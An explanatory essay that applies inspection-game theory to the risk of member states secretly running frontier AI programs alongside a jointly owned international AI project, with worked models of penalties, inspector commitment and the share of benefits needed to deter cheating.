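# Inspection games and covert national programs alongside a shared AI project

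## Joint AI projects and the temptation to keep a secret program

A joint AI project is a frontier AI project that several states own and run together, sharing its results or returns. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, which only a few organisations can afford to train. A state that joins receives a share of what the project produces, but it may have to agree not to train comparable systems at home. Its partners cannot fully observe whether it keeps its word or secretly builds a frontier system of its own while still collecting its share.

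Inspection games are mathematical models of decisions like this one. An inspector with limited means checks whether an inspectee has kept a rule that the inspectee might profit from breaking. Researchers developed the models for test bans and nuclear safeguards, but they also fit a joint AI project, where the inspectee is a member state, the inspector is a partner or a joint body, and the rule is the ban on rival programs. Ownership matters more here than in most arms treaties, because a member that cheats betrays a project it partly owns. A member's partners can therefore discourage cheating by giving it more to lose, as well as by inspecting it more closely.

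### Why states might pool frontier AI

Much of the case for pooling concerns money and computing capacity. The Paris Peace Forum, in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. A mid-sized economy can adopt foreign systems and risk coercion, or do without them and fall behind. The Forum argues that several such economies together could build competitive models. Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, raised the same worry about relying on foreign systems at a Paris summit in December 2026, saying that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026).

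The other argument for a joint project is safety. Developers in a race have reason to cut corners on safety, whereas a project without rivals could slow down or stop when its systems looked dangerous. Members would have to give up much more for this benefit, because it depends on them actually stopping the training of frontier systems outside the project. Proposals for joint projects differ mainly in how much of that outside training they would restrict.

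*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single, highly secure facility with a monopoly on advanced AI, which member states would create by treaty and support collectively. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Members would at first share in the facility's scientific results, which cost almost nothing to pass on to one more country, and later in the economic gains from general-purpose systems. Access to the research would stay limited, so a state could belong and benefit without seeing how the systems work.

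Under MAGIC, signatories would outlaw training runs above a set amount of computation, order cloud providers to block them, and verify one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a training run). Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or spot fraud, would remain legal. The proposal sets aside political feasibility and the detailed rules of enforcement, and it gives no formula for the equitable distribution it promises. A government weighing a secret program would want to know the enforcement rules and the formula. A later restatement, *Taking control* (2023), pairs the consortium with a global cap on computing power.

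"CERN for AI" borrows its name from the European particle-physics laboratory but has a different purpose. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, leaves ultimate control with the member countries. These would at first be the states of the EU and the European Economic Area, together with trusted research partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Tiers of membership would let others join later while protecting sensitive technology. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, an earlier report from the same think tank, makes trustworthy AI the core mission and puts the budget at €30–35 billion over three years. Members would pool mainly computing power, money and talent. The case for such a laboratory rests on scale, which does not require a monopoly. Unless the founding agreement banned it, a member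 could run its own frontier laboratory alongside the joint one without breaking the agreement.

The research organisation Forethought takes its model from Intelsat, the body through which the United States and its allies built a global satellite network from 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, describes how members put in capital and paid for their use of the system. In exchange, they got satellite service, a return on their investment, and free access to inventions and technical data. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions also needed some allied votes.

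Intelsat's interim agreements of 1964 disallowed separate regional networks. The definitive agreements, in force from 1973, included a procedure for setting them up, and by the 1980s regional systems were competing with Intelsat. Armed forces had their own satellites regardless of these agreements. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival network at the outset, but dropped the idea because they lacked the technology. Their restraint is therefore poor evidence of how a member would behave if it could build a rival.

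Forethought's work-in-progress note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on this history. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would own the models and other intellectual property, and private companies would develop them under contract. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders would share 15%, or less than 2% each if split evenly. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale.

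Members could train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval and under oversight to verify that the model was not gaining any meaningful ability to automate AI research. The project could change this threshold, which is a thousand times the one suggested for MAGIC. A non-member that crossed it without permission would lose its good standing, and with that its share of the profits, its access to the project's models and its AI-related trade. Under the draft, enforcement against a member would require a two-thirds vote. The United States would hold more than a third of the votes, so it could block enforcement against itself. A small founder could not do this alone, and it would also have a smaller stake to lose.

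### Official talks in late 2026

In 2026, governments worked on forums and warning channels for AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation. China describes it as a body for international cooperation and governance, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Such a body would be closer to an inspectorate than to a shared laboratory.

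In the same month, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the American text has "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI". On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a meeting of the two presidents in Shenzhen later that month would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Joint development is not on this agenda. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two powers to discuss technological cooperation, and President Trump has made clear he does not want to share the American lead.

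The nearest thing to a joint frontier project is the European Future AI Initiative, which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched on 2 December 2026. The French presidency announced it in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews, in *Intelligence artificielle*, describes a non-profit laboratory whose shareholder will be a consortium of states that the governments are still setting up. The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have pledged €800 million of this over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The seven states are also considering contributing 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, enough to keep about 11,400 processors running around the clock.

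Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes this as a joint laboratory for frontier models and gives its expected opening as the second quarter of 2027. Its ownership resembles that of a joint project, but its announced resources are about a thirtieth of those proposed in the think-tank plan for a CERN for AI, and its stated interests include models of the physical world and tools for scientific research. The reported terms cover pooled computing and a shared laboratory but place no limits on what the seven governments do at home. So some states have agreed to do advanced AI research together, but neither this launch nor the US–China dialogue includes the bargain that creates the temptation to cheat, in which a state gives up its own frontier project in exchange for a share in a common one.

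### What makes a program covert, and why a state would want one

A covert program is a frontier AI effort that a member both hides from its partners and runs in breach of the agreement. It is easy to confuse with other things that partners might fear.

A government can keep permitted national research secret without breaking the agreement. For example, a ministry could train a fraud detector under MAGIC's rules, or a model below 10²⁷ FLOP under Forethought's draft. But Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the limit would have to fall over time, because better algorithms will let developers do more with less computation. A program could therefore be lawful one year and forbidden the next, even on the same machines. Permitted work also makes illegal training runs easier to hide, since a government can carry them out in its legal data centres.

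If a state withdraws openly, its partners can see it and immediately stop payments, cut off chips or restart their own programs. The state also forfeits its share from that day. A covert program is attractive because the state continues to receive its share.

A third danger is theft of the joint project's model weights, the numbers that encode what a trained system has learned. The defence against it is security inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a study of a project run by the United States alone, recommends separate response plans for weight theft and for an adversary's own AGI development. Forethought's draft would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, and would give every founder's leadership access to kill switches in the data centres. Those measures guard against a host country seizing the project, but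 they would not reveal a second set of data centres elsewhere. A member that stole the weights could also save its hidden program years of work.

A government may run the risk because it hopes to win outright. If the first country to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage over all the others, sole possession could be worth far more than 2% of a shared project, or even 52%. The size of that advantage is uncertain, but a government that believes in it has a reason to take the risk.

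A government with no wish to dominate anyone may also start a hidden program as insurance, so that it isn't left with nothing if a partner is cheating or the host one day shuts it out. This fear is reasonable. The kill switches in Forethought's note are meant to guard against the possibility of American defection.

The best way to discourage a secret program depends on the government's motive for running one. A larger share of the joint project's benefits makes loyalty more attractive to a government that hopes to win, but does much less for one that fears it will never receive its share. That government needs evidence about its partners' conduct and some guarantee that they cannot shut it out. Unfortunately, the partners cannot easily tell which motive a government has, because a secret data centre looks the same in either case.

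### The language of inspection games

Ticket inspection on a tram line without barriers illustrates the terms. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine for riding without one is €60, and the operator has to spend some of an inspector's time on each check. A *payoff* is what a player ends up with, given the choices of both sides. A passenger who buys a ticket loses €3 whatever the inspector does, while one who dodges the fare loses €60 if an inspector comes and nothing otherwise.

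A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other. If inspectors check every ride, the passenger's best response is to buy a ticket. But if everyone buys a ticket, the operator's best response is to stop paying for checks, and then the passenger does better to ride without a ticket. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. No pair of fixed choices on the tram is an equilibrium.

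The solution is a *mixed strategy*, in which a player chooses among the options at random with set probabilities. If inspectors check one ride in twenty, unpredictably, dodging costs €3 on average, the same as a ticket, so the passenger has no reason to prefer either. Buying the ticket is cheaper only if checks are more frequent than that. The operator is willing to mix only when dodging is just common enough for the fines to cover the cost of checking.

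The probability in a mixed strategy can represent the inspector's uncertainty about what sort of government it faces, so the government need not be choosing its AI policy at random. The tram example is misleading in other ways, though. A tram operator can collect the fine and loses only a fare when a dodger gets away. Partners in an AI project may have no way to enforce a penalty against a powerful state, and they could lose everything the agreement was meant to secure if they miss a single secret program.

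Game theorists took up inspection because of the nuclear test ban. In 1962 Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed how an inspector should spread a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of occasions on which the other side might break a treaty. Later in the decade, Michael Maschler extended this work and showed that an inspector could gain by announcing a plan in advance. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty, Kilgour, von Stengel and Zamir, 1996) dates this first phase to roughly 1961–1968. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned attention to material accountancy, in which inspectors compare measured stocks of nuclear material with the recorded amounts. Because a gap may come from either theft or measurement error, the models had to include statistics. From about 1985 the field turned to treaties on missiles, conventional forces and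 chemical weapons, and to the apparent failures of safeguards in Iraq and North Korea. By the time of the handbook chapter *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), researchers were applying the same methods to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. The chapter also develops Maschler's idea as "leadership", in which the inspector announces an inspection plan and commits to it before the inspectee chooses.

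## The basic inspection game

The simplest inspection game has two players, a member of a joint AI project and an inspector. The member either complies with the agreement or runs a covert program, and the inspector either inspects the member or does not. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. The model assumes that an inspection always finds a covert program if there is one.

The member gets 0 if it complies, whether or not it is inspected. If it runs a covert program and isn't caught, it ends up d better off, after costs, than if it had complied. If the inspector catches the program, the member ends up b worse off than if it had complied. This loss consists of whatever part of its share the partners withhold, the money it spent on the program and any further penalty.

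The inspector's best outcome, with a payoff of 0, is that the member complies and no inspection takes place. An undetected covert program gives the inspector −1, and inspecting a compliant member gives −e. Catching a violation gives −a, which is still a loss because the agreement has failed even if the program is discovered. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, traces this standard assumption to Maschler. The model also assumes that e < a < 1, so the inspector would rather inspect a compliant member than catch a violation, and would rather catch a violation than miss it.

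| | Member complies | Member runs a covert program |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | member 0, inspector −e | member −b, inspector −a |
| **Inspector stays away** | member 0, inspector 0 | member +d, inspector −1 |

As in the tram example, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the member is sure it will be inspected, it complies, but the inspector can then save e by not inspecting. Without an inspection, the member gains d by cheating, and if the member is sure to cheat, the inspector does better to inspect because it gets −a instead of −1.

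The only equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies, where each player's probabilities leave the other indifferent between its two actions. Let p be the probability that the inspector inspects. Cheating then brings the member −b with probability p and d with probability 1 − p, and it is exactly as good as complying when

(1 − p)d − pb = 0, which gives p = d/(b + d).

Let q be the probability that the member runs a covert program. On average, inspecting costs the inspector (1 − q)e + qa, while staying away costs it q. These are equal when

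(1 − q)e + qa = q, which gives q = e/(e + 1 − a).

The inspection rate p depends only on the member's payoffs, and the violation rate q depends only on the inspector's. Oddly, this means that a larger penalty for a caught member lowers the inspection rate but leaves the violation rate unchanged. Suppose d = 3, e = 0.1 and a = 0.5. If a caught member loses b = 1, the inspector inspects 75% of the time. If the partners raise b to 9, the inspection rate falls to 25%. The violation rate is 0.1/0.6, or one in six, in both cases.

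The partners gain nothing from the heavier penalty. The inspector's expected loss is about 0.167 at either level, because more missed violations offset the savings on inspections. The chance that the member runs a covert program undetected rises from 1 in 24 to 1 in 8, which is worse for partners who fear a hidden frontier system above all.

### Why a heavier penalty may not reduce cheating

The political scientist George Tsebelis brought this result into the study of crime. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, compares a person deciding whether to go out without an umbrella with a driver deciding whether to speed. Unlike the chance of rain, the chance of meeting a police patrol depends on what people do, because the police would rather not patrol roads where everyone obeys the limit. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating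 a rational opponent as if it were the weather.

Someone who commits this fallacy expects a higher fine to reduce speeding. Tsebelis accepts that it may in the short run, but the police then notice that fewer drivers speed and cut their patrols, so drivers start speeding again. The adjustment stops only when violations are back at their old rate and patrols are at a lower one. The title of his later article, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990), states this conclusion.

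The same argument applies to rewards. Tsebelis proves that raising the payoff for obeying the law leaves the violation rate unchanged and lowers only the rate of enforcement. In a joint AI project, a larger share is a reward for loyalty. If the partners give a member a larger share and then inspect it less because they trust it more, the model predicts as many covert programs as before.

Tsebelis recommends reducing violations by changing the monitor's payoffs. In the example, halving the loss from a needless inspection, from 0.1 to 0.05, lowers the violation rate from one in six to one in eleven. Making a discovery more useful also helps. If early detection let the partners limit the damage, so that a fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the violation rate would fall from one in six to one in nine.

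Tsebelis argues that the result does not depend on unrealistically clever players. The same rates emerge when each side is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs, and also when both sides switch to whatever worked better last time. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) adds two models, one with uncertainty on both sides and one with more than two strategies, and again finds that penalties change police behaviour but not the level of crime. He also discusses rival models that give different results.

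Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, accept that Tsebelis's general case against treating a strategic opponent's behaviour as a fixed probability has survived its many critics. There are several reasons, however, to think that his result about penalties is fragile outside the particular game he analyses.

The result only covers penalties that are already large enough to make a caught cheat regret cheating. Tsebelis makes the same point about economic sanctions between states. If a sanction hurts the target less than the forbidden behaviour benefits it, the target always misbehaves and the other side doesn't punish it. Raising the sanction above that level therefore changes the target's behaviour, but raising it further does not.

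This threshold is higher when inspections can fail. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives each inspection only a probability λ of catching a violation. In the notation used here, the inspector must then inspect at a rate of d/(λ(b + d)) to leave the member indifferent. With d = 3, b = 9 and λ = 0.5, the required rate is 50%. If the penalty b were 1 instead of 9, the required rate would be 150%, which is impossible, so the member would cheat even if inspectors came every time.

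The result also requires that the inspector gain nothing from the penalty itself. Kolokoltsov and colleagues assume that the inspector collects the fine. In their game the equilibrium violation rate is c/(λ(l + f)), where c is the cost of inspecting, l the profit from an uncaught crime and f the fine. A larger fine makes inspection more rewarding, so fewer people violate. The partners in an AI project could get this effect by dividing a cheat's forfeited share among themselves, but they would then also profit from convicting a loyal member.

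Criminologists have also disputed what the model implies about rewards. Pradiptyo rebuilt Tsebelis's game using evidence mainly from British studies. According to a summary by Kolokoltsov and colleagues, he found that harsher punishment again reduced enforcement, but that paying people who had no criminal record could reduce offending. This conflicts with Tsebelis's theorem about rewards, so their effect seems to depend on how a model links them to both sides' choices.

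Finally, a player can usually cheat in more than one way. Tsebelis extends his argument to games with many kinds of violation, but accepts that in these games a change in payoffs may alter which kind a player chooses. A heavier penalty for building a large secret data centre might lead a government to hide smaller training runs in its lawful data centres instead. If the smaller runs were less dangerous, the penalty would have done some good without reducing the number of violations.

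Field evidence on crime doesn't settle the matter. Tsebelis cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences that found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime, and he treats this as indirect support. The support is weak, because studies using messy data would probably miss a modest effect. Later studies have had mixed results.

### Laboratory tests

Experiments can vary the penalty while holding everything else fixed. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) introduced a laboratory design for testing the game-theoretic prediction. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) reports two experiments at the University of Leipzig, in which 196 participants made a total of 5,880 decisions.

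The participants first earned money by answering quiz questions. Half of them then became inspectees and half inspectors, and they kept these roles for 30 rounds. In each round, a computer put them into new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors. Each inspectee could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector watched one inspectee and could spend 5 points to check them, receiving 10 points if the check uncovered a theft.

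The penalty for a detected theft was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. One experiment started with the low penalty and the other with the high one, so that Rauhut and Junker could separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of practice. The victim's loss doesn't affect the thief's incentives, so the equilibrium is the one derived above. A caught thief keeps the 5 points from the theft, so the net loss is 1 point under the low penalty and 20 under the high one. The predicted inspection rate is therefore 5/6, or 83%, under the low penalty and 5/25, or 20%, under the high one. The predicted theft rate is 50% under both.

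Inspectors inspected less under the higher penalty, as the theory predicts, but they adjusted much less than it requires. Inspectees stole less, although the theory predicts that they would not react. Both effects were highly significant, and the effect on theft was larger. Under the high penalty, there was more inspection and less theft than predicted, and the reverse was true under the low penalty.

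These two departures fit together, because when the penalty is 25 points, theft loses money on average if inspectors check more than 20% of the time. The inspectors had not cut back that far, so the inspectees were reasonable to avoid theft. Rauhut and Junker tried to reproduce the pattern with simulated players, adding random errors to how the players judged their surroundings or made decisions. They conclude that people fall short of full rationality in both ways, and that punishment deters because of these shortcomings.

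A later paper, *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015), examines the theory's other prediction, that better rewards for inspectors should reduce crime without increasing inspection.

It is hard to know how well these results carry over to governments. A foreign ministry has analysts who can work out what its rivals want, so it might come closer to the equilibrium than a student does. But the students had 15 rounds at each penalty level to learn from and still did not reach the equilibrium. States in a joint AI project might face the decision only a few times before it no longer matters. In that case the short-run effect of a penalty, which even Tsebelis accepts, could matter most. Partners would be unwise to rely on this, however, because it depends on inspectors being slow to cut inspections to save money.

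### Inspector leadership

The penalty result also depends on the inspector being free to inspect less once violations fall. Maschler's 1966 leadership model removes this freedom by binding the inspector to the inspection rate it announces. Only the inspector can lead, because the member can hardly announce that it plans to break the agreement.

The announced rate can be the same as before, d/(b + d). At any lower rate, the member does better on average by cheating, so it cheats. At any higher rate, complying is strictly better. At exactly d/(b + d), the two are equally good, but von Stengel proves that in the equilibrium of this game the member complies with certainty. With d = 3 and b = 9, the inspector still inspects a quarter of the time, but the member now always complies. The inspector's expected loss is 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.025, compared with 0.167 when it couldn't commit to a rate.

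The whole benefit depends on how the member behaves when it is indifferent. Maschler assumed that an indifferent inspectee would choose the option that was better for the inspector. Later authors gave a stronger argument for this behavior. Suppose the member would cheat if the inspector announced exactly 25%. The inspector could then announce 26%, at which cheating brings the member 0.74 × 3 − 0.26 × 9, or −0.12, so the member would comply. The inspector's loss would rise by only 0.001. A smaller increase would also work, so the inspector can get as close as it likes to the loss of 0.025. There is no stable outcome in which the member cheats at 25%, because the inspector could always do better by announcing slightly more.

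In practice an inspector should add a much wider margin, because it does not know the member's payoffs exactly. If it announced a rate of 24%, which is slightly too low, the member in the example would cheat for certain and the inspector's expected loss would jump to 0.88. If the government believed that a secret lead in AI was worth 9 instead of 3, deterring it would take a rate of 50%. Inspecting too often does much less harm. Even an inspector that committed itself to inspecting every time would lose only 0.1, which is less than the 0.167 it loses without commitment.

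Commitment also makes penalties useful again:

| | b = 1 | b = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection rate | 75% | 25% |
| Violation rate without commitment | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 |
| Violation rate with commitment | 0 | 0 |
| Inspector's expected loss without commitment | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Inspector's expected loss with commitment | 0.075 | 0.025 |

An inspectorate with the staff to inspect only 40% of the time can deter the member only if b is at least 4.5. Since b includes the share that a caught member forfeits, a larger share can make up for a shortage of inspectors, as long as the partners don't reduce inspections in response.

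Tsebelis considered a version in which the police choose their patrol rate first, and concluded that this did not change the equilibrium. He reasoned that if the police patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, the public would stop violating, and the police would then want to patrol less. But if the police can lower their patrol rate whenever they want, they have not committed to it. Tsebelis and von Stengel agree on the inspection rate but disagree about violations, because von Stengel's inspector has to carry out its plan even when it expects to find no violations.

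### Making the commitment credible between states

That promise is hard for a government to keep. Once every member complies, inspectors find nothing, so each inspection looks like a waste of money and a source of diplomatic friction. If members expect their partners to break the promise for these reasons, the announcement loses its effect, and the game returns to the equilibrium with one violation in six.

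Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix the overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomising device to decide when they take place. Maschler had imagined a roulette wheel. In a joint AI project, representatives of both sides might watch a monthly draw with a one-in-four chance of sending inspectors to a given member. The inspectors could not skip a required visit without the member noticing, and the member could not predict when one was coming.

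Even without a public draw, a member can tell fairly soon whether its partners are keeping their word. If they promised a 25% chance of a visit each month and kept to it, a year without a visit would happen only about 3% of the time. This check is weaker when the number of visits is fixed, because in von Stengel's multi-period version of the game the inspectee complies only while inspections remain.

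The partners can also take the decision to inspect away from whoever would save money by cancelling. They could give a standing inspectorate its own budget, paid in advance out of the project's income, and require a vote to stop an inspection rather than to start one. The opposite rule would undo the commitment. For example, if inspections needed the two-thirds majority that Forethought's draft sets for enforcement, the United States could block inspections of itself. The treaty would also have to count refusing to admit inspectors as a violation, or a member with something to hide could keep them out without penalty.

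The member has little reason to object, because its expected payoff in the example is 0 with or without the inspector's commitment. In both cases, the risk of being caught exactly offsets the gain from cheating. The partners get all of the benefit, and a loyal member shares in it whenever the inspectors visit someone else.

Nuclear safeguards are the closest working model. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, treat safeguards as a leadership game because the inspector tells the inspectee its procedures in advance. They show that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspectee then follows the rules. This fits an observation in *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter of the book *Compliance Quantified*, that inspectees in practice behave legally in the vast majority of cases. The basic equilibrium, which has a steady rate of violations,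 fits that record less well. But the record would look the same if most states did not want a bomb, so it does not prove that the announcements deter violations.

A covert AI program poses a further problem because the country running it could not observe much of the search for it. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish inspections that the inspectee can observe, such as site visits, from those it cannot, such as remote surveillance. A member can count how often inspectors visit its declared data centres, but not how many analysts a partner has assigned to study satellite images or intercepted messages. The partner would not want to reveal that number, since it would help a cheat to hide. A promise to keep inspecting known sites is therefore much easier to make believable than a promise to keep looking for unknown ones.

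## How much sharing deters a covert program

In the basic inspection game, a single number, b, covers everything a member loses when inspectors find its covert program. For a part-owner of a joint AI project, most of that loss could be its share of the project, which the partners set in the agreement. If we separate the share from the rest of b, we can calculate how much sharing would keep a member loyal at a given chance of detection.

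The model below is an illustration built from standard parts of inspection games. It is not a published result, and its numbers are invented to show how the parts interact. It starts from the basic game's threshold, d/(b + d), where d is the gain from cheating unnoticed. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) applies the same threshold to arms control treaties, with the chance of detection in place of the inspection rate.

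### The sharing threshold

Let V be the total value of the joint project and s the fraction a member receives, so a loyal member gets sV. A covert program costs c to run. With probability D, the partners find it in time to stop it, and the member loses its whole share and incurs a penalty P, for a payoff of −P − c. Otherwise, the member keeps its share and gains a further g, for a payoff of sV + g − c. The model leaves out false alarms, which would make complying less attractive.

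Complying is at least as good as cheating when

sV ≥ (1 − D)(sV + g) − DP − c.

Rearranging gives

D(sV + P) + c ≥ (1 − D)g.

The left side is what the member expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. Solving for D gives the detection probability that the partners need:

D ≥ (g − c)/(g + sV + P).

This is Avenhaus's rule with d = g − c and b = sV + P + c. Solving for s instead gives the sharing threshold, the smallest share at which the member has no reason to cheat:

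s ≥ [((1 − D)g − c)/D − P]/V.

Suppose the joint project is worth 100, an undetected covert program brings 60 and costs 5, and the penalty is 10. If the partners detect half of all covert programs (D = 0.5), the expected gain from cheating is 30, or 25 after the cost of the program. To offset this, a member who is caught must lose 50, since that happens only half the time. The penalty covers 10, so the member's share of the project must be worth the other 40, which puts the threshold at 40%.

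| Detection probability D | Sharing threshold | Most members that equal shares can deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | none needed | any number |
| 0.7 | 9% | 11 |
| 0.6 | 22% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 2 |
| 0.4 | 67.5% | 1 |
| 0.3 | out of reach (113%) | 0 |

The last column reflects the limit that shares cannot total more than 100%. At D = 0.4, the partners could give one member a large enough share to deter it, but the others would then have too little. Deterring every member of a joint project therefore requires better detection than the middle column indicates.

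Sharing affects deterrence only when D is between about 0.32 and 0.79. Above that range, the penalty and the cost of the program are enough to deter a member that receives nothing. Below it, even the whole project would not be enough. Within the range, the threshold rises faster as detection worsens. It rises by 13 percentage points when D falls from 0.7 to 0.6, and by 27.5 when D falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

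*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a more hopeful figure, using a model with the same structure in which two powers agree to pause frontier AI. Each power gets 2.5 if both comply and 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other doesn't respond. If the other finds out in time, both return to open racing, which is worth 1.0. Cheating therefore gains a power 0.7 if it goes undetected and loses it 1.5 if it is caught in time, so a detection probability of 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, is enough to deter it. The threshold is this low because each power values the agreement much more than the race.

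Gan points out that a secret advance would still succeed about 68% of the time at that threshold. Likewise, with D = 0.5 and a 40% share, a government that weighs its options as the model assumes has no reason to cheat, but one that misjudges the odds and cheats anyway has a 50% chance of getting away with it. Partners who mainly fear a hidden frontier system should therefore want better detection than deterrence alone requires.

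### How far to trust the numbers

An inspectorate can test how well its methods work, but it cannot measure how much a foreign government wants a secret lead. In a foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's monograph, the game theorist Akira Okada writes that the best way to detect a violation quickly depends only on technical quantities, such as detection probabilities, whereas a model of deterrence also needs political ones. Gan likewise acknowledges having no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and strategic control, which determine the four payoffs in the pause model.

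The share needed to deter a covert program is very sensitive to the covert gain, g. If g is 120 instead of 60, the threshold rises from 40% to 100% at D = 0.5, and from 9% to 34% at D = 0.7. Good detection therefore reduces the share the partners have to give and protects them if they misjudge a member's ambitions.

The model also assumes that a cheat goes on collecting its share for as long as its program stays hidden. That fits a government that wants a second system as insurance. A government that hopes to win outright might make the joint project worthless by succeeding, and would then lose its own share too. Suppose sole possession is worth 100 to this government, as much as the whole joint project. It then complies when

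sV ≥ 100(1 − D) − DP − c.

The threshold is still 40% at D = 0.5, but at D = 0.3 it is now 62%, where before no share was large enough. Sharing deters better than before when detection is poor, because even a successful cheat gives up its share. At D = 0.7 the threshold rises from 9% to 18%, because a successful cheat now gets a prize of 100, which is more than a small share plus a covert gain of 60.

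Finally, the thresholds hold only if the partners do not respond to a larger stake by inspecting less, as Tsebelis's analysis predicts they would.

### Only a revocable share deters

So far, a member that the partners catch has lost its entire share. In practice, it might already have spent some of the money or learned techniques that nobody can make it forget. Let ρ be the fraction of the share that the partners can still withhold. A caught member then keeps (1 − ρ)sV, and the condition becomes

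D ≥ (g − c)/(g + ρsV + P).

If a country holds half of the project and its partners can revoke the whole share, the detection probability needed to deter a covert program is 55/120, or 0.46. If the partners can withhold only half of that share, the needed probability rises to 55/95, or 0.58. If they can withhold none of it, the needed probability is 0.79 whatever the size of the share, the same as if they had shared nothing.

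A share paid in one sum at the start doesn't deter a covert program. Stafford and Trager (2022) note in *The IAEA Solution*, a study of technology races, that a laggard paid this way to stop racing can take the money and continue. Instalments work better, but they deter less as fewer payments remain. Suppose a member is to receive a share worth 50 in ten equal annual payments. It has 50 at stake in the first year but only 5 at the start of the tenth. A detection probability of 0.46 deters it at the beginning, but near the end the partners need 0.73. This is a problem for an AI project because a covert program could be most valuable in the later years.

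The partners can slow this decline by holding back part of each payment. If they keep half of every instalment until the project ends, the member still has 27.5 at stake at the start of the tenth year, and the needed detection probability falls to 0.56. But the member must then trust the partners to pay the withheld half at the end.

A member has reasons to doubt that it will receive its share. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that leading AI states could go back on promises to share benefits. It compares such promises with foreign aid. The United Nations asks rich countries to give 0.7% of national income, but in 2023 only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, exceeded that target. A member that sees only an even chance of receiving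 its share will value it half as much. In the example, this raises the detection probability needed to deter a covert program from 0.46 to 0.58, the same increase as when the partners could withhold only half.

Making a share easier to withdraw can worsen this distrust. Dennis and colleagues describe how countries might come to depend on shared AI systems, after which the provider could threaten to cut them off unless they adopted policies it wanted. A member's expected loss from cheating depends on the fraction of its share that its partners can withhold, multiplied by the chance that they would otherwise deliver it. If the partners make the whole share revocable instead of half, but this halves the member's confidence that they will deliver it, the expected loss stays the same.

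An independent trustee could keep both high by holding the money. The agreement would list the violations that forfeit a member's share and specify who decides whether one has occurred. The partners could then take a cheat's share, but no single government could withhold a loyal member's payments to win an unrelated argument.

### When sharing helps the covert program

The share may also include things that help a covert program, such as training methods that make it faster or more likely to succeed. The covert gain then grows with the share. Suppose the gain is 60 + ks, where s is 0 for a member that receives nothing and 1 for a member that receives the entire project.

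Each additional unit of share adds DρV to what the member expects to lose by cheating and (1 − D)k to what it expects to gain. The loss grows faster only when

D > k/(k + ρV).

If the detection probability D is below the critical value, a more generous agreement makes cheating more attractive. With k = 60 and ρ = 0.5, the critical value is 60/110, or 0.55. At D = 0.5, giving the member another ten percentage points of the project adds 2.5 to its expected loss from cheating and 3 to its expected gain. At D = 0.6, more sharing makes cheating slightly less attractive, but even sharing the whole project would not deter the member. At D = 0.7, a 35% share is enough to deter it, compared with 17% if the shared material were useless to a covert program.

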